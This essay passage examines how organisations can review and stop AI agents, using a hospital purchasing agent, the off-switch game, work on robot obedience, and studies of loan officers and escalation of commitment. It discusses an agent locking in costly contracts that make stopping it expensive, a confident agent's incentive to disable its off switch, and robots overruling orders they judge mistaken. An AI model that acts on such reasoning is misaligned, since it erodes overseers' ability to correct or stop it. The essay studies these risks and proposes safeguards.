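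The hospital group could split the funding, paying for an agent's first term from the purchasing budget and requiring the finance director to fund the next one. The gain would come mainly from deterring poor projects, because closing one halfway gives up the chance to recover £0.5 million. An AI agent doesn't choose whether to apply for a mandate, so the rule has to deter the department that wants the agent or the company that sells it. A seller whose agent will take two years to pay for itself might not offer it to a customer who is likely to stop after one, which is a loss if the agent would have been worth the wait.

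### How the hospital's agent could set the trap

An agent can make itself expensive to stop even if it isn't trying to keep running. Suppose the hospital group buys £4 million of saline and gloves a year on one-year contracts. In April a supplier offers a 3 per cent discount if the group buys only from that supplier for three years. The agent has been told to cut the bill, and the offer saves £120,000 a year, so it signs. Each order under the contract is still below £50,000.

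Leaving the contract early costs 10 per cent of its remaining value. The fee is about £1.16 million on the day the agent signs and £1.07 million three months later, when the director reviews the mandate. She has the formal right to withdraw the agent's authority, but leaving the contract would cost roughly nine times what the contract saves in a year.

The contract may still be a good one. If the group keeps it for three years, it saves £360,000. If it leaves after one year, it saves £120,000 but pays a fee of £776,000, a net loss of £656,000. If prices don't change, the three-year contract is the better choice as long as the chance of leaving after a year is below about 35 per cent. But the agent has no instruction to consider this chance, so it would sign even if the directors were already planning to merge two hospitals and change all their equipment.

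The director could also stop the agent, keep the contract and have a human buyer place the orders, in which case the group would pay no fee. The agent becomes hard to replace only if something else depends on it. For example, the supplier's discount might require daily orders in a format that only the agent can produce, or the group might have made its two experienced buyers redundant. A renewal report should therefore split the exit cost into the cost of replacing the agent and the cost of undoing what it has arranged.

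### Keeping the exit affordable

The most direct remedy is to limit obligations that outlast the term. The mandate could forbid contracts longer than a year, but that alone would not be enough. Suppose the agent divides the £4 million of purchases among twelve one-year contracts and signs one each month. Just after it signs the latest, £2.17 million of purchases remain across all twelve, and at a fee of 10 per cent the group would pay £217,000 to leave. A new contract begins as each one ends, so the group would always face a fee for leaving.

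A cap on the total exit cost closes that gap. With a cap of £150,000, the agent would have to stop and ask before signing any contract that would push the total higher. The check has to be in the system that issues contracts, because at LILCO a policy requiring board approval did not stop someone from signing without that approval. The group should also tell suppliers about the cap, so that they can't rely on the agent's apparent authority.

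Even a good cap covers only what finance staff can price. If the old saline supplier closes its local depot after losing the hospital's business, that loss won't appear in any contract, and the group may find in June that it cannot switch back. The agent could keep a small regular order with a second supplier, at a slightly higher cost.

The group could also accept a smaller discount in return for the right to leave. Suppose the supplier offers 2 per cent instead of 3 for a contract the group can end without a fee after one year. The group gives up £40,000 a year, but this contract is better than the original offer if the chance of leaving after a year is above 14 per cent. At the same prices, it is always better than the one-year contract. An agent told only to find the lowest price would reject it because the discount is smaller.

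Stating the exit cost at every renewal helps the director see her options narrowing. If the figure was £120,000 in March and is £1.2 million in June, she can ask what happened in between. But by June the agent has signed the contract, and a high exit cost is a good reason to keep it. If leaving costs £1.07 million and staying will lose the group £500,000, she should stay. The figure is more useful before the agent signs, when she can still refuse the contract.

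A wind-down reserve is money set aside to pay for stopping. It doesn't make stopping cheaper, because the group could have spent that money on something else, but it helps when the person deciding can't find the cash. Suppose leaving a contract would cost £120,000 now and save £300,000 over the next two years, but the purchasing department has only £50,000 to spare. Without a reserve, the department keeps the contract and the group misses out on a net saving of £180,000. LILCO had this problem on a far larger scale. The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that the company had narrowly avoided bankruptcy the year before, so it couldn't afford to write off billions of dollars.

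The group has to restrict the reserve to wind-down costs. If the department could also spend it on continuing a failing arrangement, it would always have the money for one more period, like Dewatripont and Maskin's well-funded bank. Extra time alone would not replace the reserve. Texas gives a closed agency up to a year to finish its business, but a year's notice would not remove the termination fee on a three-year contract.

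The group can avoid much of the problem by learning before it commits. In the saline example, a three-month trial with the new supplier would delay the discount and cost £30,000, while signing at once and leaving after three months would cost about £1.07 million. If the trial reliably reveals a bad supplier and the offer stays open, the trial is worth running even when the chance of a bad supplier is only about 3 per cent.

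LILCO, by contrast, ran its reactor before it knew whether the plant could open. Waiting was costly there too, because interest was mounting and the low-power test would have saved time if the plant had opened. The company would have had to weigh that saving against the cost of the clean-up, allowing for the chance that the plant never opened.

Some things take longer to learn than a trial allows. For example, three months of spring deliveries show little about how a supplier copes with a hard winter. The director could let the agent buy from the new supplier under short contracts until March, and consider an exclusive contract only after checking how many winter deliveries arrived late.

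## Can the same person catch their own mistake: loan officers and the off-switch game

When the director checks those winter deliveries, she will be judging a mandate she wrote. Renewal by the same person works only if she can recognise a bad result she failed to foresee. The off-switch game, a well-known model of when a machine should let a person stop it, rests on a similar assumption.

### The off-switch game

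*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game between a person and a robot. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it is unsure what that is. The person can't write down everything she wants, but she can judge a particular action. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to decide whether to allow it.

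Suppose the hospital's agent is considering a contract with a new supplier. It estimates a 70 per cent chance that the contract is worth £100,000 to the group and a 30 per cent chance that it will cost £150,000. Signing at once is worth £25,000 on average. If the agent first asks a director who always judges correctly, she approves the contract if it is good and refuses it if it is bad, so asking is worth £70,000 on average. This £45,000 gain shrinks as she becomes less reliable.

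| How often the director judges correctly | Value of asking her | Gain over signing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | £70,000 | £45,000 |
| 90% | £58,500 | £33,500 |
| 75% | £41,250 | £16,250 |
| 61% | About £25,000 | About £0 |
| 50% | £12,500 | −£12,500 |

*An invented off-switch game in which the director is equally reliable about good and bad contracts.*

The more confident an agent is, the more accurate its human judge must be for asking to be worthwhile. If the agent put the chance of a good contract at 95 per cent, the director would have to be right at least about 93 per cent of the time. An agent that is certain of its goal gains nothing from asking, and it has a reason to disable the off switch unless the person never makes mistakes.

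Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for the case where the robot's estimate of an action's value, *U*, follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from asking, compared with the better of acting and switching off, is

Δ = σ²E[π′(*U*)] − |μ|Pr(*C*)

π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action worth *U*, and π′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is very uncertain and her answers depend strongly on the action's value. The second term is the value that would be lost if her interventions came at random.

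If the hospital's director reads only the savings report, her answer doesn't depend on the state of the store room, so the first term is zero for that fault. If she also approves everything, the second term is zero and asking her makes no difference. In the contract example, suppose she approves every good contract but misses 90 per cent of the bad ones. Asking is still worth £29,500, slightly more than signing at once. A review that misses faults may be useless, but it can't be worse than no review unless the reviewer also refuses things she should approve.

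The hospital group doesn't need the agent to have an incentive to stop, because its ordering system can block the agent when the term ends. The game is useful here because it shows when a person's decision is worth having. It also shows that designers can't simply make an agent as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain will defer so much that it is of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that when the person is not fully rational, a robot needs some uncertainty to leave its off switch alone.

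These models cover a single decision, and the 2025 paper leaves repeated decisions to future work. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the robot can learn what the person wants only from her choice. If the robot had another source of information, it might do better to disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself.

### When disobedience would help

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) asks whether a robot should always follow orders from someone who makes mistakes. In the paper's model, a person gives an order in each round, and the robot can follow it or do something else. One robot obeys every order. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate what the person wants, then does whatever fits that estimate best. The paper proves that the best estimating robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one, provided its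 model of the person is right. The two robots always behave alike only if every order the person gives is the best one.

The estimating robot has an advantage because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose the director picks the better of two suppliers 70 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are unrelated. Over 25 choices, there is a 98 per cent chance that she picks the better one more often than not. An agent that followed her usual choice would do better than one that followed each order. In simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. With less reliable people, it had more to gain in the end but learned more slowly.

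The advantage can disappear if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose the agent's model of the director includes only price, and she orders the middle of three offers because that supplier delivers on time. Someone who wanted low prices would choose the cheapest offer, and someone who wanted high prices would choose the most expensive. No preference about price alone makes the middle offer best, so the agent treats her order as a mistake and overrules it. In the simulations, robots with missing features obeyed less than they should have, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with irrelevant extra features obeyed more and still learned to do better than the person.

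Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect a missing feature. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in their test) and checks whether each order, taken alone, fits its model. If orders often don't fit, the robot keeps obeying. This robot did better than one without the check when features were missing, and just as well when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

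This method won't find the forgotten reserve stock, because it assumes that the person knows what she wants and makes mistakes at random. If none of the director's orders mentions the reserve, the agent will wrongly infer that she doesn't value it. Milli and colleagues accept that real people's mistakes don't follow this simple pattern.

### Five reviews with the same blind spot

Repeated reviews have the same weakness. Suppose a review misses a wrong goal 90 per cent of the time. If the misses are independent, the chance that five reviews all miss it is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. But the director may miss it because she has a fixed belief, for example that another department looks after emergency stock. She will then bring that belief to every review, and the chance that all five miss the goal stays at 90 per cent.

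Most cases probably lie in between. Suppose she can't see 80 per cent of wrong goals, and has an even chance of noticing each of the others at every review. She still misses 90 per cent at the first review, but later reviews add little because they can catch at most another 10 per cent.

| Reviews | Independent misses | Some goals invisible to her | One fixed belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
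| 2 | 81% | 85% | 90% |
| 5 | 59% | 81% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 80% | 90% |

*Chance that a wrong goal survives every review, under three invented assumptions.*

A second reviewer can help catch more faults than many repeated reviews by the same person. If the head of stores would miss this kind of fault 20 per cent of the time, for reasons unrelated to the director's, both would miss it 18 per cent of the time. The director would need 17 independent reviews to do as well alone.

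### People responsible for a failing choice

A person may also resist evidence that her own decision was wrong. *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested this with 240 business students who played managers making an investment. Some were responsible for an earlier investment and others were not, and that investment had turned out either well or badly. Those responsible for a choice that had failed put more money into it.

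Attempts to repeat this have given uneven results. FORRT's replication register page, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists a failed attempt from 2021 and a mixed one from 2022, which asked whether changing the person responsible reduces the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support. Dunegan tested the idea in a working organization and found conditional support for giving later decisions to someone who hadn't made the first one. The effect seems real in some settings, but a director may not always show it, and a new reviewer may not always remove it.

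A banker who approved a loan that goes bad must decide whether to admit it, by setting money aside for the loss (a provision) or by writing the loan off. Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks for nine years. Turnover among senior executives predicted both provisions and write-offs, but neither predicted turnover. This fits the idea that newcomers admit old mistakes more easily, although a board that wanted to clean up its accounts might also have hired new executives to do it.

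Chulkov and Barron similarly report, in *Escalation of commitment and CEO departures*, that firms pulled back from failing commitments after a chief executive left. Their data cover more than 3,000 US firms between 1992 and 2018. They point out that a firm may dismiss an executive because it has discovered the failing commitment, so the departure may not cause the change.

*Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* (Sarkar, Subramanian and Tantri, 2019) largely avoids this problem by studying government-owned banks in India, where chief executives leave at a retirement age that the government sets. It examines 79 changes of chief executive. In the new chief executive's first quarter, provisions rose by 8.5 per cent relative to income. The extra provisions mostly reflected information about loans that later went bad, so the new chief executives weren't just making the accounts look worse.

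But Sarkar and colleagues suggest that the newcomers were becoming cautious to protect themselves from problems they couldn't yet see, rather than mainly revealing the truth. Lending fell by about 7 per cent in the year of the change, and not because the new executives had stopped rolling over bad loans. Share prices fell by 1.7 per cent around the newcomers' first results, whereas earlier studies had found that prices rise when a bank reveals the truth. A new director at the hospital might likewise stop a useful agent to avoid blame for something her predecessor approved, so she should have to explain a refusal as carefully as a renewal.

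### Loan officers who expected a successor

The prospect of a new reviewer can also change what the current one reports. *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini, 2008) uses records on 100 loan officers and 1,248 borrowing firms from a multinational bank in Argentina. The bank recommended moving each officer to different borrowers after three years. Each month an officer rated how likely each of her firms was to default, with 1 as the safest rating. She had also recommended how much to lend, so a bad rating could make her earlier judgement look poor.

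Hertzberg and colleagues compared these ratings with those that other banks gave the same firms. At the end of an officer's second year with a firm, a rating of 2 predicted no more defaults than a rating of 1. By the end of the third year, when the officer was likely to be moved, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1. The ratings also became less optimistic.

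The improvement appeared even when the officer stayed with the firm after three years, so expecting a successor was enough to produce it. Computer-calculated ratings based on the firms' accounts and repayment records showed no such change, which suggests that officers had been withholding bad news they already had.

Officers had a career incentive to report bad news before a successor exposed it. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year later managed 15 per cent fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. A successor who reported bad news in her first six months suffered no such penalty. The threat of exposure made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, perhaps because their reputations were already settled. The published version, *Information and incentives inside the firm* (2010), adds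 that rotation made the bank's lending more sensitive to officers' reports.

The officers were withholding bad news, but the hospital's director doesn't know about the reserve stock. Expecting a successor might encourage her to record doubts she already has, but she can't report something she hasn't noticed. Around a rotation, outgoing and incoming officers' ratings predicted defaults equally well, so most of the benefit in this bank came from honesty, and the new officers' fresh view added little accuracy.

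However, *Costs of Job Rotation* uses loan records to show that rotation worsens performance when officers rely on information that nobody can verify, such as an impression of a borrower's character. The bank then can't tell whether the old officer or the new one is to blame for a bad loan, so both have less reason to work hard. Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015), in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*, studied Chinese banks that gave more authority to individual loan officers. The officers' ratings became better predictors of how loans turned out, and were more informative when the officer and the manager approving the loan had worked together longer. A hospital group that changes its reviewer too often would lose some of the shared knowledge that comes from working together.

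### What real consequences can reveal

A person who made a mistake when approving a plan may catch it at renewal, because she can then see what the plan has done instead of having to imagine what it will do. A director who forgot to mention reserve stock in January may recognise a shortage immediately when she reads that six days of stock are left. The off-switch game also assumes that a person can judge an action even though she couldn't write down her goals completely.

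The reply works for some errors better than others.

| The director's error | What she is likely to see at renewal | Who might notice it first |
|---|---|---|
| She forgot something she cares about, such as reserve stock | A shortage, if the report includes a stock count | The head of stores |
| She misjudged an effect, such as how a cheap supplier would perform | Late deliveries | The staff who receive them |
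| She underestimated a rare danger | Usually nothing | Someone who worked through the last shortage |
| She didn't realise that the work would burden others | Only the complaints that reach her | Ward staff and patients |
| She chose a poor measure of success | Good results | Someone who uses a different measure |

*Errors in a mandate and what a renewal might reveal.*

If a supplier fails badly once every four years on average, the chance of seeing such a failure is about 6 per cent in any one quarter and 22 per cent in a full year. Four quarterly renewals would therefore probably show nothing wrong, even if they were based entirely on real results. A poor measure is even harder to notice because success on the wrong target looks like a reason to continue, as it did with the heart drugs in CAST.

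Real results are better evidence than a plan, but they don't make the director an impartial judge of the plan. She sees them only after some of the harm is done, and she has to connect them to her own decision. If a ward runs out of gloves, she may blame the supplier. Each renewal also makes her responsible for more of what the agent has done, so she may find it harder to admit the problem in September than in March.

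### Giving someone else a say

A second approver is the simplest remedy. Suppose two people each catch half the faults when they review alone. If their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75 per cent. But each may relax because the other is also checking. If that halves their catch rates, the pair catches only 44 per cent, fewer than one person reviewing alone. Two approvers also refuse more good mandates. If each wrongly refuses one in ten, and either can stop the agent, together they refuse 19 per cent.

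The second approver should therefore write down a decision before seeing the director's, and should see evidence she hasn't relied on. A finance director with the same savings report would probably share her mistake, but the head of stores, working from the warehouse count, probably wouldn't.

Rotation suits high-stakes mandates that last for years, provided the outgoing reviewer leaves records that her successor can check. In the Argentine bank, ratings were least informative in the middle of an officer's time with a firm, when a successor was still far off. The hospital group could avoid this by giving each quarterly renewal a one-in-four chance of going to a different reviewer. Someone else would then have a 68 per cent chance of examining the mandate within a year, and the director could not predict which quarter it would be. Nobody seems to have tested random assignment of reviewers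 on AI agents. *Management Turnover, Regulatory Oversight, and Performance* (Palvia, 2008) gives some indirect support for outside reviewers. In data from more than 3,800 US banks, poor ratings from government examiners led to more changes of executives, and banks that replaced executives after such ratings later performed better.

However, reviewers differ even when they do the same job. *Manager characteristics and the informativeness of banks' loan loss provisioning* (Bischof and Rudolf, 2025) found that individual managers account for about 19 per cent of banks' provisions. If a new reviewer reverses the director's decision, the agent may have become worse or the new reviewer may be stricter. The written reasons and the stock count should help the group tell which.

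People affected by the agent can contribute to its renewal without having a vote. A ward manager could send a short comment before each renewal, directly to the mandate's reviewer so that the purchasing team can't filter it. This takes much less work than a second full review. Someone still has to check the comments, because they will include complaints about changes that were worth making, such as a switch to a cheaper brand of gloves that works equally well.

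Stopping conditions that the director writes at the start make a bad result harder to excuse, but they don't cover what she forgot. She could ask the head of stores and a ward manager to write one condition each before the agent starts. The head of stores would probably protect the reserve stock, even if the director had never thought about it.

The agent can also raise doubts without being asked. If old purchase records show that the hospital used to replace expired saline, it could ask whether the director still wants that reserve. This question gives her something new to consider, unlike a fifth review of the same savings report. Milli and colleagues' check for missing features suggests that the agent should also report a mismatch if staff keep buying saline by hand after it has stopped and its model of their goals can't explain why.

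If an agent asked the director about every discontinued item, the useful question would soon be lost among hundreds of others. The agent could instead rank its uncertain guesses by how much would change if they were wrong, and send her the top three with each renewal report. But an overconfident agent would leave out the guesses she most needs to check, so this can only supplement the other reviewers.

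### Who may overrule the principal

These remedies give other people influence over a goal that may not be theirs to judge, and they may mistake a disagreement about what is worth doing for an error. Suppose a retired man tells an agent to sell his record collection over the next year and give the money to a small theatre. His daughter thinks this is foolish. If the agent needed her approval at each renewal, she could stop him from doing what he wanted with his own property, even though he had made no mistake.

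The off-switch game doesn't justify giving the daughter that power. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that an autonomous car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't show the child an off switch, because a toddler's ability to reason is limited. They add that this reason wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. Even if the father is sometimes careless with money, that alone doesn't give his daughter authority over his records.

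She can still give him information. If she knows that the theatre closed in April, telling him may change his mind without taking the decision away from him. The agent can do the same, and can wait for his answer if the sale is irreversible. Milli and colleagues' estimating robot would go further and act on its own view of what he wants. Their proof that this produces better results depends on the robot having the right model of his preferences. Even if it does, the proof doesn't show that he would accept being overruled.

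The hospital's director has weaker grounds to object, because she is spending the group's money on its behalf and patients bear much of the risk if the store room is empty. The board can reasonably require a second approval, as it might for a large payment. Patients and ward staff also have a claim to be heard, because they are defending their own interests rather than correcting her private preferences.

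The head of stores can establish how long the reserve will last and how long a replacement delivery takes, but he isn't the right person to set the savings target. The director should decide whether the group accepts less stock in return for lower costs, or the board should if she lacks the authority to take that risk. The group could let the head of stores delay a renewal for a week and refer the question to the board, without letting him rewrite the mandate. If the board sees the count and still wants the full 10 per cent cut, he should be free to record his objection but has no right to keep blocking the renewal over it.
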